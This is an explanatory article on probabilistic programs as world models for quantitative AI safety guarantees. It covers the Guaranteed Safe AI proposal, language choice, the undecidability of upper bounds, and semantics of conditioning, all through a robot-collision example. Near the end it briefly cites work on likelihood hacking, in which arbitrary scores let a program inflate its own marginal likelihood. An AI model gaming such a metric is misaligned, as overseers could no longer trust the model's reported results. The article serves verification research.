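# Probabilistic programming languages as representations of world models

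## Probabilistic programs, world models and safety claims

A probabilistic program is computer code that draws random values and may condition on observations, and so defines a probability distribution. Statisticians write such programs to fit models to data, cognitive scientists to describe human reasoning, and engineers to simulate the surroundings of a car or a robot. Some AI safety researchers also want to use them to describe the environment in which an AI system acts, perhaps precisely enough to support a proof that the system will rarely do harm there. Such an analysis usually produces a probability of failure, and much of the subject concerns whether that number is a proven upper bound or only an estimate.

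### Sampling and conditioning

*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) describes a probabilistic language as a notation for distributions that looks much like normal programming, with calls to a random number generator and an extra "observe" instruction. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, likewise distinguishes a "sample" instruction, which generates a random value, from an "observe" instruction, which records that some random quantity took a particular value. The well-known languages Church, Stan, Pyro and Gen all offer versions of both instructions.

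A probabilistic program without observations is a simulator. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, a textbook by van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), uses "model" in this sense, for code that can produce every possible outcome, each corresponding to a particular set of random values. Each run gives one outcome, and the distribution covers all possible runs. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its random choices, and the probability of a result is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that end in it.

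Conditioning removes the runs that disagree with what someone has seen. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) has an example with two fair coins. Before any observation there are four equally likely outcomes. Suppose we learn that the coins did not both land heads. Three outcomes remain, still equally likely, and in one of them the first coin is heads, so the probability of heads on the first coin falls from 1/2 to 1/3. For quantities with separate, countable values, this is Bayes' rule:

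P(X = x | Z = z) = P(X = x and Z = z) / P(Z = z)

Here X is the unknown and Z the thing observed. The distribution of X before the observation is the prior. The probability of the observation given a value of X is the likelihood, and multiplying the two gives the numerator. The denominator is the total weight of all the runs that agree with the observation. Its names are the normalising constant and the marginal likelihood. The result on the left, the distribution over the unknowns after conditioning, is the posterior. (Continuous quantities need more care, because any exact reading of one has probability zero and the rule would then divide by zero.)

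### A robot, a sensor and a shift

This section uses one small example throughout. A robot's shift consists of rounds. In each round, an obstacle is in the robot's path with probability 0.1. When an obstacle is present, the robot's sensor misses it with probability 0.05; when the path is clear, the sensor raises a false alarm with probability 0.02. The robot moves if the sensor reports nothing and otherwise waits. If it moves when an obstacle is present, it collides and the shift ends. After a round without a collision, the shift ends with probability 0.2; otherwise another round follows. In the code below, `flip(p)` returns true with probability p.

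```
def shift():
    while True:
        obstacle = flip(0.1)
        if obstacle:
            report = flip(0.95)
        else:
            report = flip(0.02)
        moves = not report
        if moves and obstacle:
            return "collision"
        if flip(0.2):
            return "safe"
```

Suppose the sensor reports an obstacle. Bayes' rule gives the probability that one is there. The prior probability of an obstacle is 0.1 and the likelihood of a report, given an obstacle, is 0.95, so the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The probability of a clear path and a false report is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The normalising constant is therefore 0.095 + 0.018 = 0.113, and the posterior probability of an obstacle is 0.095 / 0.113, or about 0.84. If the sensor reports nothing, the probability of an obstacle falls from 0.1 to 0.005 / 0.887, or about 0.0056.

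For safety the question is how likely a collision is in a whole shift. Call that probability p. In any one round a collision needs an obstacle and a miss, which has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. With probability 0.995 the round passes without a collision, and with probability 0.8 the shift then goes on. At that point the robot is exactly where it was at the start, since every round draws its values afresh, so the chance of a collision from there on is p again. This gives

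p = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.8 × p = 0.005 + 0.796p

and hence p = 0.005 / 0.204, about 0.0245. The denominator has a direct reading. A round ends the shift either by a collision (0.005) or by a safe finish (0.995 × 0.2 = 0.199), and 0.204 is the sum of the two. The false-alarm rate appears nowhere in the result. False alarms make the robot wait, which costs time but cannot cause a collision in this model.

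The loop has no fixed length, so the derivation has to account for runs that might never halt. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, write a recursion of the same shape in Church: a function flips a coin and, depending on the result, either stops or calls itself again. They note that some programs define no proper distribution because they have a positive probability of never halting. The program for the robot's shift stops with probability 1, because the chance that it is still running after n rounds is 0.796 to the power n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The probabilities of "collision" and "safe" therefore add up to one.

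A safety claim here is a statement that, under a given model of the world, the probability of a named bad event is at most a given number. For the robot, the claim is that the probability of a collision during a shift is at most 0.025. This is only just true of the program above, under which the expected number of collisions in 10,000 shifts is about 245, compared with a limit of 250.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

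*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, presents the most developed case for making claims of this form about AI systems. It argues that testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) can find failures but cannot show that none remain, and that a system used where mistakes are very harmful should come with a quantitative guarantee. The paper proposes building that guarantee from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its environment. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable in terms of that model. The verifier checks the system against the other two and produces the guarantee, ideally with a certificate, evidence that a simpler program or a person can check independently.

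An appendix to the paper formalizes this, and the robot example fits the definition with little adjustment. A policy maps what the system has seen and done so far to its next action. In the code, the policy is the single line `moves = not report`, and nearly everything else belongs to the world model. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, here the probability of a collision, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permitted set, in this case the numbers from 0 to 0.025. The appendix also lets a world model return a set of distributions when no single one is justified, a provision intended above all for modelling people.

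Dalrymple and colleagues call probabilistic programs "a promising formalism for world modeling" because they combine features that other formalisms rarely offer together. A world model for this purpose has to be expressive enough to describe a complicated environment, and the people who rely on it have to be able to inspect it. Program code can combine random choices, symbolic rules and learned components, and a competent reader can go through it line by line. Researchers can also use existing inference methods to fit or refine the model from data. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Scenic, a probabilistic language for describing traffic scenes, as an example of the approach having some practical success in self-driving cars.

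The paper grades the assurance a world model provides from 0 to 5, depending on where the model came from. Level 0 has no model, and Level 1 has a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 has a machine-learned model that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models proposed by human experts. Level 3 uses probabilistic causal models that domain experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Programs written by language models would reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

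The paper places models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high given its own descriptions of those levels. An engineer would have measured or guessed the robot's figure of 0.05 for missed obstacles, not derived it from physics. A carefully reviewed version of the robot program is a Level 3 model, and most hand-written models involving people or markets could hardly rank higher.

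An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then weakens accordingly. Second, an AI system able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate prediction is possible. Third, every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second reply is the weakest here, because a dangerous system's ability to predict its surroundings does not mean that people could write the same knowledge down in a form they can audit. The third is right, but writing an assumption down makes it easier to challenge without making it more likely to be true.

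### What the verifier has to deliver

The paper also grades verifiers, from 0 to 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing. For probabilistic programs, the interesting levels start at Level 6, probabilistic inference with asymptotic convergence, which means the method would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 7 only directs the search towards likely trouble first. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 is a sound bound, a number proven to lie on the stated side of the true probability. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check, although the paper accepts Level 9 as sufficient for a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check such a proof.

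The robot example shows the difference between Level 6 and Level 8. Suppose a verifier checks every possible shift of up to 20 rounds. The shifts it has not reached have a total probability of 0.796 to the power 20, or about 0.0104. A Level 8 verifier can quantify this remainder and add it to the probability of the collisions it has already found, which gives a sound upper bound on the probability of a collision. A Level 6 verifier may check the shifts equally well, but it cannot quantify the remainder.

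The paper is ambiguous about whether Level 6 is enough. Its discussion of verifiers says that strong guarantees need Level 8, 9 or 10. However, its definition of a guaranteed safe system accepts a "proof certificate, probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance", and the appendix allows verifiers that never terminate and only keep improving their estimates. The third version, dated July 2024, leaves both statements unchanged from the second. One can reconcile them by reading the definition as the boundary of a research programme and the levels as a ranking within it. But then a system can meet the definition of "guaranteed safe" even if nobody can state an upper bound on its failure probability at any given time. A safety claim with a fixed limit, such as 0.025, therefore has to meet the stricter standard.

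### Bound, confidence statement, estimate

A sound bound does not depend on chance. If a valid proof shows that the robot's collision probability is at most 0.025, the bound is certain to hold under the program. An error can come only from the program's description of the world or from a fault in the proof or the software that checked it. However, the proof cannot rely on unjustified assumptions, such as that failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention two redundant components, each failing with probability at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, both components fail together with probability at most 1/n². Without independence, the best available bound is 1/n, because the two might always fail together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming independence when verifying software agents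 that must obey security policies. Some of the checks in such a policy, such as a detector of personal data, can make mistakes. The paper's method computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds whatever the correlations between the checks.

A confidence statement comes from independent random trials and has a stated chance of being wrong. Suppose someone runs the robot program 10,000 times and counts 245 collisions. The usual calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.027 at 95% confidence, which means that a limit computed this way falls below the true probability in at most about one experiment in twenty. The claim of 0.025 is true, but this experiment fails to establish it because the true probability is so close to 0.025.

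Such figures are easy to overinterpret. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles, provided conditions stay the same. If failures occur independently at exactly that rate, a car still has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, so the record supports the conclusion with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, it supports a rate below three per million miles. The levels have no separate category for statements of this kind. Such statements apply at finite run time, as Level 8 requires, but they leave a residual chance of error that a Level 9 bound excludes.

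Most inference on probabilistic programs produces an estimate without a proof or a stated error rate. Suppose the miss rate of 0.05 is unknown and an engineer wants to infer it from the sensor's logs. A standard method, likelihood weighting, draws many candidate values from the prior, weights each by how well it explains the logs, and takes a weighted average. Saad notes that the answer is typically biased for any finite number of draws and converges on the right value only as the number grows without limit. After a million draws, the engineer has an estimate of the collision probability that may be very accurate. But the robot's true collision probability is only 2% below its limit, and the method's convergence doesn't establish whether the estimate is off by less than that.

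## Choosing a language and how much it may express

The code for the robot's shift is ordinary Python apart from `flip`, so an engineer who wants to analyse it with existing tools has to rewrite it in a probabilistic language. These languages differ in which models they can express and how they perform inference. The robot's loop is a good test of what a language can express because the code doesn't limit the number of rounds in a shift, and therefore the number of random choices. A universal language can express such a program because it allows unrestricted recursion and lets the number of random choices depend on earlier ones. A restricted language excludes some of these programs, usually to make inference faster or exact.

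### Church

Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012), in *Church*, introduced a universal language that combines Lisp with random choice. Its foundation is the lambda calculus, a formal system in which all computation consists of defining functions and applying them. The robot's shift takes a few lines:

```
(define (shift policy)
  (let* ((obstacle (flip 0.1))
         (report (if obstacle (flip 0.95) (flip 0.02)))
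         (moves (policy report)))
    (cond ((and moves obstacle) 'collision)
          ((flip 0.2) 'safe)
          (else (shift policy)))))

(shift (lambda (report) (not report)))
```

The Church function calls itself where the Python version used a loop. It also takes the robot's policy as an argument, because functions in Church can receive and return other functions. The engineer can therefore change the policy without changing the world model. For example, under a policy that always moves, the collision probability rises from 0.0245 to 0.1 / 0.28, or about 0.36.

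Church can also memoise random choices. Two calls to `(flip)` agree only half the time, but a memoised function makes its random choice once for each argument and returns the same answer from then on. The line `(define miss-rate (mem (lambda (sensor) (beta 1 19))))` therefore gives each sensor its own fixed, hidden miss rate. The engineer doesn't have to say in advance how many sensors there are.

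The simplest way to answer a conditional question in Church is to run the program repeatedly until a run satisfies the condition. Suppose the engineer wants to know how many rounds typically precede a collision. About one shift in 41 ends in a collision, so each usable run takes 41 attempts on average. The usable runs follow the posterior exactly, but they are random samples, so a probability computed from them can at best be stated with some level of confidence. Goodman and colleagues expected this method to be too slow in general, so they added a version of Metropolis–Hastings sampling. It takes an existing run, changes one random choice at a time, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes the distribution of runs approach the posterior in the long term. They acknowledge in the Church paper that the language's flexibility makes inference substantially harder, and that their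 implementation was too slow for typical machine learning.

In their later chapter on the language of thought, Goodman and colleagues state a theorem that the small calculus underlying Church can represent any computable distribution. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) likewise state that the most expressive probabilistic languages all describe the same class of distributions, those from which a computer can sample to any accuracy. An engineer choosing between two of these universal languages can therefore represent the same distributions in either, so the choice depends on the inference methods and on how easily people can read the code.

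### Stan

Stan, a language that statisticians use widely, allows only a fixed set of continuous unknowns. A Stan program declares these and the data, and computes the logarithm of a probability density over them. The usual inference method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats a setting of the unknowns as a particle rolling over a surface whose shape comes from that density. To move the particle, it needs the slope of the surface, which is not defined for a discrete unknown such as the result of a coin flip.

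According to Stan's *Latent Discrete Parameters*, a chapter of the user's guide, modellers can still handle many discrete unknowns by summing them out: they add up the probabilities of all the possible values by hand and give Stan the total. Stan's account of the mathematics assumes that each discrete unknown has finitely many values. The number of rounds in a shift has no such limit, so the engineer has to find the infinite sum on paper first. If the miss rate is an unknown m, the argument that gave 0.005 / 0.204 now gives

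p(m) = 0.1m / (0.2 + 0.08m)

and the following program infers m from the number of collisions in a log of past shifts:

```
data {
  int<lower=0> shifts;
  int<lower=0, upper=shifts> collisions;
}
parameters {
  real<lower=0, upper=1> miss;
}
model {
  miss ~ beta(1, 19);
  collisions ~ binomial(shifts, 0.1 * miss / (0.2 + 0.08 * miss));
}
```

This is short, and Stan will usually fit it quickly. But one formula replaces the rounds, the obstacles and the sensor reports, so someone auditing the model has to repeat the algebra to find out what it assumes. A small change, such as a battery that runs down by a random amount each round, might make such a formula impossible to write. Stan allows loops and random draws in a separate block that runs after inference, so it can simulate the shift round by round, but it cannot infer anything about the random choices inside that simulation.

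### Pyro, Gen and Scenic

Pyro is a Python library built on the machine-learning framework PyTorch. The robot's `while` loop carries over almost unchanged, except that each random choice needs its own name, such as "obstacle in round 7". Pyro's characteristic method is variational inference. The user writes a second program that describes a simpler family of distributions, and an optimiser adjusts that program's parameters to bring its distribution as close to the posterior as the family allows. According to Goodman and colleagues, Pyro can train a neural network to produce this approximation. Networks can also form part of the model itself, which raises separate problems. Variational inference doesn't show how good the best available approximation is, and according to *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2022), the chosen family is not guaranteed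 to allow any particular degree of closeness.

Gen, which runs inside the language Julia, also accepts the robot's loop. It is distinctive in letting users program the inference as well as the model. For example, blind simulation produces a collision in one of every 41 shifts. To study those collisions, a Gen user could write a proposal (a program that generates likely candidates) that forces an obstacle and a missed detection in the final round. Gen then computes weights that correct for the forced events. A good proposal can save a lot of computing time, but the answer from finitely many weighted samples is still an estimate.

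Scenic, the driving language that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, has a narrower purpose. A Scenic program places cars, pedestrians and other objects by rules such as "ahead of the robot by 5 to 10 metres", with random values for the distances, and adds conditions that the finished scene must satisfy. The software draws scenes at random and discards those that break the conditions. The code that lays out a scene cannot branch on random values, so the robot's loop could not go there, but it could go into a behaviour, a piece of Scenic code that controls an object while a simulation runs. An external driving simulator computes how the cars move. For a safety claim, the world model is therefore the Scenic program together with the simulator, and a proof would have to cover both.

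### Programs in place of planning languages

Researchers in automated planning usually describe actions and their effects in dedicated languages such as PDDL and RDDL. *Probabilistic Programs as an Action Description Language* (Brafman, Tolpin and Wertheim, 2023) argues for using probabilistic programs instead, because programmers already know how to write them and because the dedicated languages cannot express some natural problems.

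One of the paper's examples is a swarm of locusts in a nature reserve of nine cells. The swarm moves twice a night and eats half the plants in every cell it enters, and the managers can spray one cell in advance. RDDL, the richest of the planning languages in active use, describes a time step as layers of variables and gives each variable a value only once. Each extra move per night therefore needs another layer, whereas a program needs only a higher limit on a loop. In another example, a robot tidying a children's room knows of three toys at the start and may discover up to two more every minute, with no maximum. RDDL cannot describe this problem because it requires a fixed set of variables. The examples are persuasive evidence of what people can write down, but weaker evidence about planning, since the probabilistic versions are pseudocode and the paper reports no experiments with them.

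Brafman and colleagues anticipate the objection that such expressive models are hard to reason about and that many questions about them are undecidable. They reply that sampling and gradient-based methods work well in practice. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants a good plan and can tolerate an occasional misjudgement, but a safety claim needs a bound that holds without exception. They also propose to treat verification as an ordinary query, even for the worst possible policy, by conditioning the model on the bad event. This seems mistaken for worst cases, because conditioning on a collision shows which policies make collisions likely, given some prior over policies, but does not give the highest collision probability that any policy can reach.

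### The cost without loops

Exact inference is difficult even for programs that always stop after a fixed number of coin flips. For example, a program might flip n fair coins and report a failure if the results satisfy a given logical formula. The probability of failure is the number of coin sequences that satisfy the formula, divided by 2 to the power n, so computing it exactly also gives the number of solutions to the formula. Counting these solutions is one of the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions something has. Exact inference for finite discrete programs is therefore #P-hard, and most computer scientists expect that no efficient algorithm for it exists. Even deciding whether the failure probability is zero is NP-hard, because it amounts to deciding whether the formula has any solution.

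Conditioning can be hard even when simulation is easy. Ackerman and colleagues mention an example from cryptography, in which a program picks a random string and applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Sampling the string given the function's output requires reversing it.

The robot's shift is far from these worst cases. After 20 rounds there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, histories in which the shift is still going on. But every round starts from the same state, so a solver that detects this can do 20 multiplications instead of listing every history. Exact solvers such as Dice, SPPL and PSI depend on finding this kind of structure.

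### The cost of loops

When a language allows unbounded loops, some questions about its programs have no general algorithm. *On the hardness of analyzing probabilistic programs* (Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2018), which extends *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015), works out exactly how unsolvable these questions are. The programs it studies have assignments, biased coin flips and `while` loops, but no continuous values or conditioning, so the loops alone cause the difficulty.

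Lower bounds on the collision probability are the easiest to prove. A computer can follow every possible sequence of coin flips for longer and longer and add up the probabilities of the runs that have ended in a collision. This total never falls. If the collision probability is greater than some number q, the total eventually exceeds q, which proves that the collision probability does too.

A safety claim such as "the collision probability is at most 0.025" is the negation of "more than 0.025", so running the program for long enough will refute the claim if it is false, but no general method can confirm it whenever it is true. A construction adapted from Kaminski and colleagues shows why. Given any ordinary program Q, a new program flips a fair coin. On heads, it reports a collision at once. On tails, it runs Q and reports a collision if Q ever stops. The collision probability is 1 if Q stops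 and 1/2 if Q runs forever. A method that could confirm every true claim of the form "at most 1/2" could therefore confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. Turing's result on the halting problem rules this out.

A strict upper bound, "less than q", is harder still. It holds if there is some positive margin such that, for every running time, the total stays at least that far below q. Logicians rank undecidable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. Lower bounds need only one "there is", so they are on the first level with the halting problem, while strict upper bounds are on the second. With a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem, a computer could confirm true strict upper bounds but might still search forever on a false one. Deciding whether a probability equals q exactly is also on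 the second level, but "for every" comes before "there is", so the device would help to refute false statements but not to confirm true ones. For variances, even lower bounds are on the second level.

Termination is as hard to decide as exact equality. Katoen, in *Probabilistic Programs. Verified. Push Button*, calls probabilistic programs "more undecidable" than ordinary ones. If an ordinary program's input is chosen at random, with every possible input having positive probability, the combined program stops with probability 1 only if the original stops on every input. Deciding almost-sure termination on one input is therefore as hard as deciding ordinary termination on all inputs. This matters for Church, whose definition leaves the result of a query undefined if the program runs forever with positive probability. The user has to establish termination separately, and no tool can do this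 for every program.

A program can stop with probability 1 and still have an infinite expected running time. Kaminski and colleagues give the example of a counter that starts at 10, goes up or down by one on each flip of a fair coin, and stops at zero. Another of their examples joins two pieces that each have a finite expected running time. The first doubles a number each time it flips a fair coin and stops after two flips on average. The second counts that number down to zero. The number is 2^k with probability 1/2^k, so each k adds one step to the average, and the expected running time of the combination is infinite. An engineer who has checked each module of a world model separately therefore can't assume that the whole model has a finite expected running time.

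### What an upper bound needs

All these results concern methods that would work for every program. A particular claim about a particular program may still have a proof, and the claim about the robot has a very short one. But the difference between lower and upper bounds affects easy programs too. After 20 rounds of the robot's shift, the finished runs give a lower bound of 0.0243 on the collision probability, already close to the true value of 0.0245. The probability that the shift is still in progress is 0.0104, so the upper bound is 0.0347, well above the limit of 0.025.

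Running a program longer helps only as much as it reduces the probability that the program is still unfinished. For the robot, this probability shrinks quickly. It drops below 0.01 after 21 rounds, and after 34 rounds the upper bound is about 0.0249, which proves the claim. For the counter that starts at 10, the probability of still running after n steps is roughly 8 divided by the square root of n, so it takes about 640,000 steps to drop below 0.01. If a program has a positive probability of running forever, an upper bound computed this way always exceeds the true value by at least that probability.

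The engineer can avoid part of the problem by changing the specification to count a shift that never ends as a failure. The claim is then that the shift ends safely with probability at least 0.975. A computer can confirm the strict version of this lower bound, "more than 0.975", whenever it is true. The change doesn't affect the failure probability if the program stops with probability 1. Otherwise it overstates the danger, which is the safer direction for an error.

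A restricted language can achieve the same thing by capping the loop. If the robot's program runs for at most 34 rounds and returns "collision" when it reaches the cap, the new program is finite, and its failure probability of 0.0249 is a sound upper bound for the original. A universal language is more convenient for writing the robot's world model, but the claim does not require one. This approach does not extend to every model, since some would need a cap so large that the finite program becomes intractable.

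### Conditioning on continuous data

Kaminski and colleagues leave out observations, though observations can make the problem harder. When observations take separate, countable values, a computer can evaluate Bayes' rule under mild assumptions. For continuous observations, the rule would divide by zero, and no such general method exists. Ackerman and colleagues construct two random quantities between 0 and 1 that a computer can sample to any accuracy. Computing the conditional distribution of one given the other would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can do it. They also construct a version in which the conditional probabilities vary smoothly with the observation, and the conditional distribution is still uncomputable.

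This is consistent with the claim, in the chapter on the language of thought, that Church's simple inference methods are universal, because the claim holds for conditions that a run satisfies with positive probability. Repeated attempts eventually satisfy such a condition. Strictly speaking, Church has no continuous observations, since it stores real numbers with finite precision. But a simulated distance would almost never match a recorded one to the last digit, so repeating runs until it did would be useless in practice.

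Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning becomes computable if the observation is a true value plus independent noise with a bounded, computable density. A model of a range sensor with Gaussian error meets this condition, but a model in which the sensor reports the exact distance may not. Real sensors are noisy, so engineers have good reason to include the noise anyway.

Conditioning also increases the error that unfinished runs can cause. Let a be the total weight of the finished runs that agree with the observation, b the part of a that ends in failure, and u the most weight that unfinished runs could still add. The posterior probability of failure then lies between b / (a + u) and (b + u) / (a + u). If the observation is rare and a is only 0.01, the 0.0104 left over after 20 rounds makes this interval about 0.51 wide. Weights that come from densities can exceed 1, and without a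 limit on them u may be infinite, which makes even the lower bound useless.

### Features and methods

Sound methods exist for each of these difficulties, though none works on every program. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* replaces single random values with intervals and derives lower and upper bounds on the posterior from them. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (2025) belongs to a line of work that proves bounds on expected values directly from the program text, including for programs with unbounded loops and continuous distributions. The table leaves out simulation, Metropolis–Hastings and variational inference because they usually produce a confidence statement or an estimate. A program with several of the listed features needs a method or combination of methods that covers all of them.

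| Feature of the program | Main obstacle | Methods that can still give a sound bound |
|---|---|---|
| Finite discrete choices | The number of runs can grow exponentially | Enumeration; exact solvers such as Dice that exploit structure |
| Unbounded loops or recursion | Unfinished runs may still end in failure | A cap on the loop, with unfinished runs counted as failures; proofs about the loop as a whole; exact solutions for some restricted loops |
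| Continuous values | Sums over runs become integrals | Symbolic integration, as in PSI, where it succeeds; intervals, as in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*; proofs, as in *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* |
| Conditioning | The answer depends on the normalising constant | Exact inference; otherwise bounds from both sides on the failure weight and the normalising constant |
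| Neural parts | The network has no short formula to reason with | Proven limits on the network's outputs, combined with one of the methods above |

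## Fixing what the program means

The robot's collision probability of 0.0245 comes from an informal reading of the code, in which every `flip` is independent and a variable keeps its value once drawn. A proof needs a formal semantics, a rule that assigns a mathematical object to every program in the language. Without one, "the probability that the program fails" has no defined value, and if two tools return different answers, nobody can say which is wrong.

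Some compilers replace a variable with the expression that produced it, a routine optimisation that can change what a probabilistic program means. If a compiler did this to `obstacle` in the robot's collision test, the test would flip a new coin instead of reusing the old result. The robot moves in 88.7% of rounds, so a round would end in a collision with probability 0.887 × 0.1 = 0.0887, and the probability of a collision over a whole shift would rise from 0.0245 to about 0.33. In *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels*, Vákár and Ong (2018) treat settling which changes to a program are safe as the basic use of a semantics. They add that tests rarely cover programs with random branches well, which makes proofs more valuable for uses such as self-driving cars.

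### Programs as maps between distributions

In 1981 Dexter Kozen published a semantics in which a program takes a distribution over the possible states before it runs and returns a distribution over the states afterwards. For a round of the robot's shift, only three states matter. Let r, c and s be the probabilities that the shift is still running, has ended in a collision or has ended safely. One round is then the map

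(r, c, s) → (0.796r, c + 0.005r, s + 0.199r)

A new shift starts at (1, 0, 0). After one round the distribution is (0.796, 0.005, 0.199), and after two it is about (0.634, 0.009, 0.357). The meaning of the loop is the limit of this sequence, (0, 0.0245, 0.9755). If a loop can run forever, the probabilities of its results add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that it never stops.

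These maps are linear, so a mixture of starting distributions produces the same mixture of results. Geoffroy (2021), in *Extensional Denotational Semantics of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs, Beyond the Discrete Case*, points out that, as a consequence, two programs in Kozen's model that agree on every fixed input also agree on every random input. An engineer who rewrites the code for a round therefore only has to compare the two versions from each fixed starting state.

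Kozen later gave an equivalent semantics that works backwards, as Dahlqvist and Kozen (2019) recount in *Semantics of higher-order probabilistic programs with conditioning*. It takes a quantity measured after the program runs and returns its expected value before the run. The equation p = 0.005 + 0.796p was an informal use of this second version.

### Weights and the final division

Conditioning removes some of the probability. The table follows one round in which the sensor reports nothing.

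| Outcome | Prior probability | Weight after the observation | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, missed | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0056 |
| Obstacle, reported | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear path, no report | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.9944 |
| Clear path, false alarm | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.887 | 1 |

The third column is a measure. It gives every set of outcomes a weight of zero or more, and the weights of non-overlapping sets add up to the weight of their union, but the total need not be 1. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.887 (the normalising constant), gives the posterior. *Kleisli Semantics for Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (2017) notes that this works only if the total is not zero.

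A program that sometimes runs forever could leave the same 0.113 missing. Suppose the robot's software froze whenever the sensor reported an obstacle. The finished runs would have the same weights as in the table, and dividing by their total would give a posterior that looked valid, even though the robot froze in 11.3% of rounds. A tool therefore has to distinguish probability lost to conditioning from probability lost to non-termination, or someone has to prove first that the program terminates.

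The result also depends on where the program divides. Suppose an engineer wants to study shifts in which the sensor never reports anything, and puts the observation inside the loop. These shifts last 3.4 rounds on average if the program multiplies the weights through the whole shift and divides once at the end, but 4.9 if it divides after every round. Bayes' rule applied to the whole shift gives the first answer. Each further round is another chance for a report, so silence is evidence that the shift was short, and dividing after every round discards that evidence.

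Either way, the probability of a collision in these silent shifts is 0.005 / 0.1814, or about 0.0276. This is above the limit of 0.025 because excluding the rounds with reports removes rounds in which the robot safely waited. The original claim is still true, since it covers all shifts, but anyone making a safety claim has to state whether it refers to the distribution before or after conditioning.

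### Observe and score

Besides "observe", many languages have a "score" instruction, which multiplies the weight of the current run by any positive number. *Density-Based Semantics for Reactive Probabilistic Programming* (Baudart, Mandel and Tasson, 2023) defines "observe" in terms of "score". In its example, a program tracks a boat by radar. The program draws the boat's next position from a Gaussian around the predicted one, then multiplies the run's weight by the probability density of the radar reading, given that position.

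Saad shows that the translation also works in reverse. An exponential distribution with rate w has density w at zero, so `score(w)` has the same effect as observing the value 0 from that distribution. It also has the same effect as observing a Gaussian with variance 1/(2πw²) at its mean. The program text doesn't determine which of these observations, if either, the modeller had in mind. This gives an auditor a reason to prefer `observe`, which at least specifies a distribution and a reading to check against the sensor. Arbitrary scores also allow a program to inflate its own marginal likelihood, the subject of *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026).

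Scores can also destroy the posterior altogether. One of Saad's examples has two lines:

```
x = sample normal(0, 1)
score exp(x*x)
```

The density of x falls like exp(−x²/2) while the score grows like exp(x²), so their product grows without limit and the normalising constant is infinite. Standard distributions can also make the constant infinite, without an explicit score. For example, a program might give the variance of a Gaussian with mean 0 a gamma prior with shape u, then observe a value of exactly 0. Small variances make the density at 0 very large, and if u is 0.5 or less, the prior gives them enough probability to make the normalising constant infinite. This could happen to an engineer who leaves a sensor's noise level unknown and then enters a reading that matches the prediction exactly.

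The constant is zero if the runs that the observation allows have total probability zero. Saad's example draws x and y uniformly between 0 and 1, computes 2x − y, and requires the result to equal a particular number. With probability 1, a run fails this test and gets weight zero.

Software may not detect either problem. According to Saad, some systems return runs whose weights are all zero without warning. When the constant is infinite, a sampler still adds up finitely many finite weights and prints an average as usual. If the observations are discrete, each weight is a probability, so the constant cannot exceed 1 but can still be zero. For a fixed number of continuous observations, the engineer can keep the constant finite by setting a minimum noise level, which bounds each density.

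### Changing the order of statements

The flip that decides whether the robot's shift ends does not depend on the obstacle, so a compiler should be able to draw it at the start of the round. In the semantics, drawing x and then y corresponds to an integral over y inside an integral over x, and swapping the statements swaps the integrals. Swapping the integrals never changes the result for probability distributions, but it can for infinite measures.

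Vákár and Ong give a counterexample in which the order of integration changes the total. It uses two measures on the real line, one that counts the points in a set and one that gives the set's length. The set being measured contains the pairs (x, y) with x = y and both between 0 and 1, where x is measured by counting and y by length. Each x has a single matching y, which has length zero, so integrating over y first gives a total of 0. Integrating over x first gives 1 for each y, because each y has exactly one matching x, and integrating that over an interval of length 1 gives a total of 1.

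Infinite measures are easy to produce. A program can draw x from a normal distribution and score the run by one divided by the density at x. The score cancels the density, so each interval has a weight equal to its length and the whole line has infinite weight. If the program then discards x and returns "done", that single result has infinite weight.

Textbooks mostly deal with sigma-finite measures, whose outcomes can be divided into countably many separate pieces of finite weight. Length on the real line is sigma-finite because the line can be divided into intervals of length 1. The infinite weight on "done" is not, because a single point cannot be divided. Each step of the program met the textbook condition, but together they produced a measure that does not.

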